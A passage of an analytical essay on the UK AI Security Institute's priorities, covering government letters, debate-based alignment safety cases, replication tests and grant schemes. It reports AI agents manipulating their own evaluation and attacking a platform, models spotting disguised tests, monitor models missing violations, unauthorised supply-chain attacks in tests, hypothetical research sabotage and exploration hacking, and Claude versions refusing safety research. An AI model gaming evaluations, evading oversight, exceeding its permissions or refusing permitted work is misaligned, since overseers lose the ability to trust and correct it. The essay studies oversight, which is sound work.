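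The post on the Effective Altruism Forum is better evidence about who applied. Its writer, who stated that they had no connection with Hogarth or the taskforce, noted that he seemed to take existential risk seriously and encouraged others to answer his call. People in the community spread the word and may well have filled more of the jobs as a result, but Hogarth had already decided to advertise for safety researchers.

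### Starmer and the persistence test

Starmer came to power promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Ritchie quotes this Labour manifesto commitment in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, and was still calling on the government to deliver it when Burnham took over. In office, Starmer's government gave more prominence to growth. The AI Security Institute's research agenda opens with AI's place in a plan to "kickstart an era of economic growth" and then moves to security risks. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had already renamed the institute by then.

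Work on loss of control continued all the same. In March 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two months later the institute published a paper on how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Sunak's personal beliefs cannot explain research that his successor's government was still funding nearly two years after he left office.

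However, Starmer's government is a fairly weak test of whether the institute's research priorities would persist. A prime minister who cares mainly about growth may leave a safety institute alone, and Sunak also talked about growth and public services when he launched the taskforce. There is no sign that Starmer tried and failed to stop the work on loss of control.

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, used his annual speech on threats to the country to raise the future risk of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. His interest makes it more plausible that an institute staffed by security officials would also have looked at loss of control, at least eventually.

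Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, also advised Starmer on AI. She joined the institute in October 2023, according to its *Fourth progress report*, so she worked there both before and after the change of government. Her role as an adviser gave the institute a way to defend its priorities that most research bodies lack. Her advice to Starmer is not public, and its effect on his decisions is unknown.

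### Burnham and the letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham's government also focused first on growth. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced another AI taskforce, under the scientist Lord Vallance, to pursue growth, prosperity and better public services. By September MPs were asking Burnham about the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, and the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" in his answer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September he committed Britain to working towards standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The institute's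 *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) took up that commitment in October.

Two months later the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. In their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that companies were speeding up AI development by using AI to build their next models. Their main conclusion was that, if development continues as it is now, AI may improve faster than people's means of supervising and controlling it, though they said they were highly uncertain about this. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes their warning that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human direction, might arrive only once the process was under way.

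Most of the evidence on self-improvement came from the companies. OpenAI's researchers were each directing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, adds an estimate by the testing organisation METR that models were improving about twice as fast as before because AI was helping to develop them.

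On oversight, de Zoete and Burnikell could use their own institute's tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. When the testers used it to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, which should have made the job easier. People had also read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that Anthropic's automated monitoring had flagged. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports the directors' view that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

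The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out the letter's main conclusion, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports, and said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had also asked the institute to publish the letter. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, none of them about discrimination: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

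Here, unlike in spring 2023, the advice plainly went from staff to leader, so staff were not simply acting on a leader's beliefs. The institute's directors supplied the argument and some of the wording, and a prime minister repeated them to Parliament within a day.

It is less clear that the letter changed Burnham's mind. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis the day before its date, as Sunak had in 2023. A cabinet committee and a set of international principles also take more than a day to prepare. The letter may partly have made public the advice he had already accepted, perhaps from the same people.

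Events would also have pushed any prime minister in this direction, even one who had never met anyone from the AI safety community. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation, and around 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. A week before the hearing, a cyberattack that Burnham said was enabled by AI forced services at Britain's welfare department offline. The country's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since July.

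### Separating leaders from staff

In Britain, the choice of a broad subject can be separated from the choice of problems within it. Sunak's government turned to safety before it had a research team, so different recruits in the autumn of 2023 would probably still have worked on extreme risks, though they might not have started with autonomous replication. Sunak's beliefs cannot be the whole explanation either, because the work continued after his government left office.

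The British case cannot separate Sunak's influence from that of the people around him. Clifford was advising before the change of direction, the company heads then spoke to Sunak, and Hogarth arrived when the direction changed. None of the three prime ministers has met resistance from the institute after asking for less work on loss of control or more on bias. Such resistance would be much better evidence of staff influence than anything in the British case so far. Without it, the case gives little idea of whether the recruits crowded out work on social harms.

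The letter offers narrower evidence of the staff's influence. Almost any group of officials would have warned Burnham about AI-assisted cyberattacks that week. But the letter also told him that a model could recognise a disguised test, and that it missed more violations when it could read another model's reasoning. Those findings required staff who had thought to measure such things.

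## Alignment and safety-case research inside the UK institute

Sunak's ministers chose extreme risks as the institute's subject before they had a research team, so the staff's influence should be easiest to find in the narrower problems the researchers took up within that subject. The UK institute's alignment research is the best place to look. In 2025 its researchers set out how a company might one day argue that a very capable AI system is honest. Their approach relied on a training method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had proposed that method with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018.

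### Irving and the new teams

Before joining the government, Irving led OpenAI's Reflection Team and Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, which both worked on the safety of very advanced AI. The *third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced his appointment as a research director and described him as "best known for debate". The selection problem applies even to this single appointment, because the institute's chair knew he was hiring a debate researcher.

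Hogarth's institute seems to have left the choice of topics fairly open, though. Most of its technical work in early 2024 was testing models. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalled asking what he would do there if others were already doing the testing. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he went to a whiteboard and wrote a long list. This is unusually direct evidence of a recruit choosing his own topics, but the post was meant to attract other researchers, so Irving had a reason to emphasize that freedom.

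Irving had no plan to rebuild his old team when he arrived. In 2024 he told TIME (*Geoffrey Irving*) that safety research was progressing too slowly and he needed to work on coordination instead. In his farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he had expected to put technical safety research aside and advise on policy. He called this "a bad take" because he had underestimated how much useful research people could do outside the AI companies.

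He started in April 2024, and the institute set up a Safety Case Team shortly afterwards. In August AISI announced that the work would focus on loss of control and autonomy. The institute later split the team into several, and by March 2025 it was hiring for separate control and alignment teams, according to AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Benjamin Hilton became head of alignment. He lists his earlier employers as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and, in the civil service, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for International Trade. Jacob Pfau, another member of the alignment team, had been posting research ideas since early 2023, before the institute existed, on whether language models understand their own situation.

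Work on autonomy predates all of these teams and Irving's arrival, so he cannot have been the source of that priority. The taskforce announced tests for autonomous replication in September 2023. In February 2024, two months before Irving started, Hogarth listed autonomous systems among the institute's four areas of testing. This area included whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI. Hogarth named the cognitive neuroscientist Chris Summerfield as leader of the work on societal impacts but gave no leader for autonomy.

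### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and the institute took its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for cyberattacks. Researchers from GovAI and the institute, including Irving and Hilton, wrote it.

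Their starting claim is that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so they turn it into narrower ones in three steps:

1. The developer lists the easiest ways in which the system could help an attacker. For example, someone without expertise might use it to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the system cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.
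2. The developer chooses practice exercises that stand in for each kind of attack.
3. The developer runs the exercises and checks whether the system lifts an attacker to the level of a more skilled one, such as a cybersecurity apprentice.

The results are the evidence, and arguments connect the steps. The developer has to support each argument, such as that the list of attacks is complete enough or that the exercises resemble real attacks. The developer also writes down "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. One problem is that nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case.

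The developer needs no theory of alignment for any of this, because the argument is that the system could not do serious damage even if it tried, whatever its goals. A security agency with no interest in alignment could have written much the same document.

However, this kind of argument stops working as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. A developer with a model like that must argue either that its safeguards would stop an attack or, in an alignment safety case, that the model will reliably behave well even though it could do harm.

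### Debate before the institute

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people judge to be good, which works only if people can tell which answers are good. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two copies of a system to argue against each other. Both copies answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the copy that gave the most true, useful information, and only that copy gets the reward.

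"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds better to the judge. The first then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think matters most, not every argument about every destination. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

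They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with a simple program H that has to work quickly:

- If H answers a question q alone, it can deal only with problems that have a quick solution (the class P).
- If an AI system proposes a solution x and H checks it, H can also deal with problems whose solutions are quick to check (NP). The answer is yes if there exists an x for which H(q, x) is true.
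- If a second system can object with y, the answer is yes only if there exists an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y.

Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

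Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose one debater falsely states how many primes there are below a million. She must also state how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false too. Her opponent picks a false one, and she has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

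The proof assumes perfect players, and the only experiment in the 2018 paper was small. Two agents took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels revealed, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Researchers soon found that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can find the mistake in a reasonable time, although both know there is one. This serious weakness is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving was still working on the theory of debate at Google DeepMind in November 2023, the month before he agreed to join the institute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related difficulty, which is that an honest debater in the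 2018 version might need an impossibly long computation to win. The paper presents debates that the honest side can win with a manageable computation, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power.

### The 2025 sketch

Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025) used this research to outline a complete safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They called it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

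The imagined system is an AI researcher, somewhat better than human researchers, that an AI company uses internally. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results, and the company then builds its next models on false conclusions.

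The developer trains the system through a newer form of debate, in which one debater (Alice) breaks her answer into smaller claims and the other (Bob) estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Pfau explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving's co-author at Google DeepMind, led the work on this version. The developer must then defend four claims.

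**The system has learned to play the debate game well.** Neither debater should be able to gain much by changing strategy. The developer can check that further training no longer improves the results. But a system might deliberately avoid trying a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. Nobody knows how to rule this out, and the researchers call that a major gap.

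**Playing well means giving correct answers.** People cannot check the answers directly, so the researchers compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that examines every possible argument and counterargument. They assume this procedure would find the truth, and hope to prove that debate gives nearly the same result with a fraction of the work. The proof would work only if small errors in Bob's estimates did not change the outcome, and the researchers left a blank where the evidence for this would go. They also expect human judges to be one of the hardest parts, since judges can share the same biases.

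**The system stays honest in use.** The developer keeps holding debates about the system's answers and actions, and keeps retraining it on the results.

**The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.** The researchers make the worst-case assumption that every error is a deliberate step in a plan. For illustration, if the system takes 10,000 actions and gets 0.1% wrong, it makes about ten errors, so the developer must show that sabotage would take many more than ten. The finished paper must also pass several separate debates about whether it is true.

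The fourth claim limits where a developer could use the argument. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, k the number of decisions before the next round of retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the fraction of decisions that the training signal wrongly approves. The total loss compared with a fully aligned system is at most proportional to ρk√T + ρε′T, so the average loss per decision is at most proportional to ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as the system makes more decisions, because retraining corrects its mistakes, but the second stays the same. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the bound is too large to be useful. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the sketch to uses where one mistake does little harm, and say that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

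### Turning gaps into research problems

The sketch is useful mainly because it exposes gaps that researchers can work on. In May 2025 the alignment team published a plan to write such sketches, find the gaps, and turn each one into a question that specialists could answer without understanding the whole safety case. AISI wanted to reach and fund complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and cognitive scientists who had never worked on alignment, and it later gave them grants through a scheme called the Alignment Project. The team thought there were already enough questions for ten times as many theorists as the field had.

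| Gap in the debate safety case | Research problem | Relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| A debater can hide a mistake that neither side can find | Design a debate in which this strategy loses | Complexity theory |
| A system may avoid strategies it does not want training to reinforce | Estimate how much reward it is missing | Learning theory, interpretability |
| Judges may make the same mistake repeatedly | Detect when a small share of wrong judgements could reverse the answer | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
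| Small errors in the estimates may change the outcome | Turn unstable computations into stable ones | Theoretical computer science |
| A system may choose among equally good answers to serve a hidden aim | Make that choice effectively random | Game theory, reinforcement learning |

Some of these problems would matter even if researchers did not use debate. A system that can hold back during training is a problem for any training method, and Pfau hoped that other researchers could replace debate with a different method and arrive at the same questions. One reader who commented on the plan online did not expect debate to work but still thought the smaller problems were useful.

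### Measuring autonomous replication

The institute's best-known autonomy evaluation, RepliBench, came out in spring 2025. It measures the abilities a model would need to replicate autonomously, such as obtaining computing power. The institute tests these abilities separately because a model with most of them may still be unable to replicate.

The AI Security Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but cautioned that the gains came only in controlled, simplified environments. By December 2025 it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. The figures therefore measure what models could do when asked, and provide little evidence about alignment.

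RepliBench is weaker evidence than the debate sketch that staff backgrounds shaped the institute's research, because the idea of testing for replication probably came from ARC Evals and the taskforce's advisers as much as from the institute's own researchers.

The institute's research on AI control began before any developer had control measures in place, according to *Reflections on AISI*.

### The work of 2026 and Irving's departure

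In 2026 the institute began testing real models for this hypothetical danger. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, much like the system in the debate sketch. They found no confirmed sabotage in four frontier models, although two versions of Anthropic's Claude often refused to help with safety-related research.

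The results were worse later in the year. In September, AISI reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. In October, it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident. Other teams released the May report on oversight and a test of whether AI agents can break out of the closed environments in which developers run them.

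The alignment team continued with theory. In April it published an essay on how to study the motivations of AI models, and in May a paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Pfau posted both online. The paper examines the hope that AI agents could do much of the alignment research. Irving described one plan for this, which begins with building agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests.

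Several of the team's researchers then left. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that they had joined with Timaeus, a small organisation working on alignment theory, to found a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders include Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute, and it plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its only funder so far. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. By comparison, AISI's *About* gives the whole institute's funding as £66 million a year.

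If the institute stops researching debate now that Irving has gone, its interest in the subject probably depended on him and his colleagues. It is too early to tell. The institute's blog had no post about debate between June and late October 2026, but it had none in May 2025 either, when the alignment team instead announced the sketch on LessWrong, a web forum popular in the safety community.

### What other staff might have chosen

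AI companies had already taken up much of this agenda. When the institute announced its safety-case work in August 2024, it noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* counted more than 11 company safety frameworks by February 2025. Another early paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), deliberately followed those frameworks in concentrating on catastrophic risks. Any government body that tested these companies' models would have had to understand the risks the companies tracked, including autonomy. But the companies' influence is not fully separate from that of staff backgrounds, since Irving had led safety teams at two of them and Jade Leung came to the institute from OpenAI.

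The institute's version of safety cases came through safety researchers, although a civil servant could easily have suggested the idea. British engineers and defence officials had used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for advanced AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote it, had just left the institute. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the institute's researchers built directly on that framework.

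The same critique suggests what safety engineers might have done differently. Engineers in established industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, starting with its design. The critics object that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished system before release. An institute staffed from the nuclear or aviation industry would probably have paid more attention to how companies design and manage their systems, and less to proofs about training.

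Security staff are the most plausible alternative recruits, and by 2026 they would have had good reasons to study AI systems that disobey. The institute's own incident happened during a cyber test, the kind of work a security agency would have chosen anyway. There is little sign that security officials opposed the alignment research. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was running the institute in late 2025 while this research continued. An AISI job advertisement describes a new team under Hilton that would use expertise from the national security community to model loss of control. But security staff would probably have started this work later. In August 2024, when the institute chose loss of control as the focus of its safety cases, it acknowledged that existing models were not yet capable enough to cause it.

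Different staff would therefore probably still have produced the cyber misuse safety case and some test of autonomy. They might well have reached safety cases for loss of control and tests for sabotage by 2026, after the incidents of that summer. They very probably would not have chosen debate, proofs about what a system learns at the end of training, or the search for ways to detect exploration hacking. A government that wanted alignment research could have funded many other approaches, and AISI said that its early focus on honesty and mathematical guarantees set it somewhat apart from others in the field. Even another recruit from the safety community would probably have chosen something else, so the debate research reflects the influence of Irving and his collaborators more than that of the community as a whole.

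## What the UK institute's grant schemes paid for

The UK institute's own research depends partly on what its staff already know how to do. Its grants are less constrained because it can pay outsiders in almost any field, so the subjects it funds are a useful second measure of its priorities. Of the three schemes it has run, the first funded research on protecting society from the effects of AI, and the last and largest funded alignment research.

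### The Systemic Safety Grants

AISI announced the Systemic Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and opened applications that autumn. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* puts the budget at £4 million initially and £8.5 million later, with up to £200,000 per project. AISI's partners were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, both part of the public research funder UK Research and Innovation.

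"Systemic" research meant studying the settings in which people use AI rather than the models themselves. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines the subject as the broader risks to society from AI deployment. A guide for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), links it to sociotechnical research, which studies how AI affects people and society, and to the engineering discipline of making infrastructure safer. ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists three examples of suitable work: improving trust in authentic media, protecting energy or healthcare systems from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and measuring the side effects of AI systems that act autonomously on digital platforms. A researcher from the bias tradition would have found much of this familiar, although none of the three examples concerned discrimination.

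Outside experts did most of the screening. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, EPSRC and Innovate UK led the evaluation of more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers narrowed these to 82, which went to an expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security firm NCC Group. AISI chose the final 20 projects and had announced them by June 2025, a few months after the government renamed the institute.

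Seven of the 20 projects concern misinformation, privacy, or AI's effects on workers and public services. One of these is about vision models that can use a photograph to work out where someone is. Six concern safety in particular settings, such as hospitals, courts and hazardous industries. Four study the behaviour of AI agents, either on a computer's operating system or in groups where they might compete or collude. One is about keeping data confidential while a model processes it, and one can't be classified because its title is too vague. Only one project, at Oxford, is clearly about alignment. It is about how AI systems should choose between two options when neither is simply better.

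None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, though the projects on courts and public services may well deal with them. The rejected applications are not public, so it's impossible to tell whether few bias researchers applied or whether the reviewers or AISI turned them down. Still, discrimination was not a visible priority even in the institute's most socially focused scheme, which it ran with a research council.

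### The Challenge Fund

On 5 March 2025, within weeks of the institute changing its name, ministers launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented the scheme as part of the institute's "renewed security focus" and a way to encourage businesses to adopt AI.

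Despite the security language, much of the fund's scope concerned loss of control. ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists its four priority areas as safeguards against misuse, control, alignment and societal resilience. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, described alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. Society's ability to cope with AI, the whole subject of the first scheme, was now one of four priorities.

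AISI's researchers also worked more closely with applicants this time. Each shortlisted team spent about two weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute, according to AISI's *Grants*. The launch announcement mentions no research council. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts, lists the fund's closing date as 1 August 2025. AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners, so the fund is evidence only of what the institute wanted to pay for.

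### The Alignment Project

Two days before the Challenge Fund closed, AISI launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* names nine partners, including Canada's institute, the AI company Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and ARIA, the British research funder that Clifford chaired. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Researchers could receive up to £1 million, five times the limit in the earlier schemes, and companies could seek venture capital.

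This was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI asked for research on control and alignment that would reduce safety and security risks from misaligned systems. It would consider work on data privacy or policy only if that work was relevant to these aims.

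The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several other funders joined at the same time, bringing total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

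Many of the winners had made their careers outside AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and whether developers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. A Stanford team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli is testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model they will get, and perhaps steer training towards an aligned one.

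Other projects are closer to the safety community's traditional concerns. Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The ELLIS Institute in Germany received two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026).

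LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which could make this award look like a conflict of interest. However, the board's published role is to guide the fund's direction, and a separate panel assessed the full applications. AISI also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

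The table sorts the awards in the two schemes with known results. The figures for the Systemic Safety Grants are based on project titles and AISI's short descriptions. All 60 Alignment Project awards are listed under alignment and control because that was the scheme's purpose, although a few may be on related subjects.

| Type of risk | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1 | 60 |
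| Behaviour of AI agents | 4 | 0 |
| Misinformation, privacy, workers and public services | 7 | 0 |
| Safety in particular settings | 6 | 0 |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **60** |

The four projects on AI agents arguably count as work on loss of control, but moving them would raise the first scheme's total for alignment and control only to five. The more important problem is that AISI restricted both competitions in advance, steering applicants away from work on models in the first and requiring a link to alignment or control in the second. The totals therefore reflect what AISI chose to fund and provide little evidence of what researchers would have proposed in an open competition.

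### How much of the money was AISI's to direct

The first scheme's twenty grants of up to £200,000 cost at most £4 million, so the £27 million Alignment Project looks almost seven times as large. This comparison exaggerates the institute's preference for alignment, because some of the £27 million came from partners who would not have paid for anything else. Anthropic and OpenAI had no obvious reason to fund a British study of discrimination in hiring. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR limited its money to Canadian projects, announcing four awards of 165,000 Canadian dollars each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each partner could also score applications by its own criteria.

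The British government's share of the £27 million is not clear from the announcements. Even if the government had paid all of it over two years, the yearly cost would have been about a fifth of the institute's £66 million annual budget. Most of the institute's money goes elsewhere, so the grants are a poor guide to its overall priorities.

Announced budgets are also not the same as spending. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, with payments made monthly in arrears once researchers report on agreed milestones, so much of the money awarded in February 2026 is probably still unspent. The first scheme's planned increase to £8.5 million may never have happened. AISI had said it would invite bids for larger projects after the first 20 grants, but there is no sign that it did.

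A funder may also use grants to cover subjects its own staff neglect. This could plausibly explain the Systemic Safety Grants, since the institute was busy testing models and may have left research on courts and workplaces to universities. It explains the Alignment Project less well, because AISI lists alignment and control among its in-house research areas. The gap that project addressed was a shortage of theorists in the wider field.

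### Who wrote the call and chose the projects

The institute's researchers had a large influence on the Alignment Project's call for proposals. When AISI published the call on LessWrong, it explained that some subjects, such as scalable oversight and debate, had more detail because its alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had worked on them. *Our priority research areas*, the version on AISI's own website, has a similar explanation without the example. Given Irving's earlier work on debate, this is a clear positive result on the fingerprint test.

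People outside the institute helped to write the call too. *Research Areas in AI Control (The Alignment Project by UK AISI)* (Stastny, Korbak and colleagues, 2025) set out the questions on AI control. One of its five authors was Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that specialises in the subject. He was also one of the fund's seven advisers. The others were academics or company researchers, among them Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar. Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln publicly welcomed the fund's interest in provable guarantees, which the alignment team already favoured. None of the seven advisers was there to represent research on bias or consumer harm.

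AISI's staff also had more say over which applications survived in the Alignment Project than in the Systemic Safety Grants. In the Systemic Safety Grants, they chose from applications that outside reviewers had already approved. In the Alignment Project, the institute's research sponsors judged the initial applications and rejected nearly nine in ten. The sponsors then helped the remaining 101 teams improve their proposals before an independent panel reviewed them and a selection board decided which to fund. The panel could reject a proposal that the sponsors liked, but it did not see most of the applications they had turned down.

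### Why the money moved to alignment

Outside funders probably made the Alignment Project bigger, but they did not start the move to alignment. In March 2025, AISI made alignment and control two of the Challenge Fund's four priorities without announcing any outside partners. OpenAI and Microsoft did not publicly join the Alignment Project until February 2026, five months after applications had closed. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of projects without affecting which ones AISI chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

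The security framing did not hold back work on alignment either. AISI launched the Alignment Project five months after publicly narrowing its focus to security, and the fund nearly doubled in size over the following months. Officials described alignment as a security problem. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said at the launch that alignment work safeguarded national security and had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's first grant scheme, which had a different focus.

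The narrowing to security better explains what happened to research on social effects. AISI did not replace the Systemic Safety Grants with a similar scheme, and it encouraged unsuccessful applicants to apply to the Alignment Project. But a government that cared only about security could have spent the money on defending against cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would have had little reason to recruit complexity theorists unless someone inside the institute had explained why they were useful.

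Staff preference is therefore the most likely reason the money went to alignment in particular. Hiring from the safety community does not fully explain the choice, though, because the institute already employed many such recruits, including Irving, when it announced the Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024. By the following spring, it had a dedicated alignment team with a research plan and a list of problems for outsiders to solve. Models had also become more capable, which would have made alignment seem more urgent to almost any staff.

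The fund's future is uncertain. Ministers promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, AISI was stating on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although other academic grants would follow. Irving and several of his colleagues had left by then, and in October AISI's *Jobs at AI Security Institute* still listed a senior vacancy in the alignment team. AISI has not given a reason for the change. Possible reasons include the departures, a lack of partner money, and the more urgent work that followed that summer's incidents.

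## The UK institute's change of name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change helps separate the influence of ministers from that of staff, because ministers described the institute's job differently while Hogarth, Irving and Leung all stayed. Ministers probably removed any subject that disappeared at that point. If staff had carried on with a subject that ministers had ruled out, that would be good evidence of staff influence.

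### What Kyle announced

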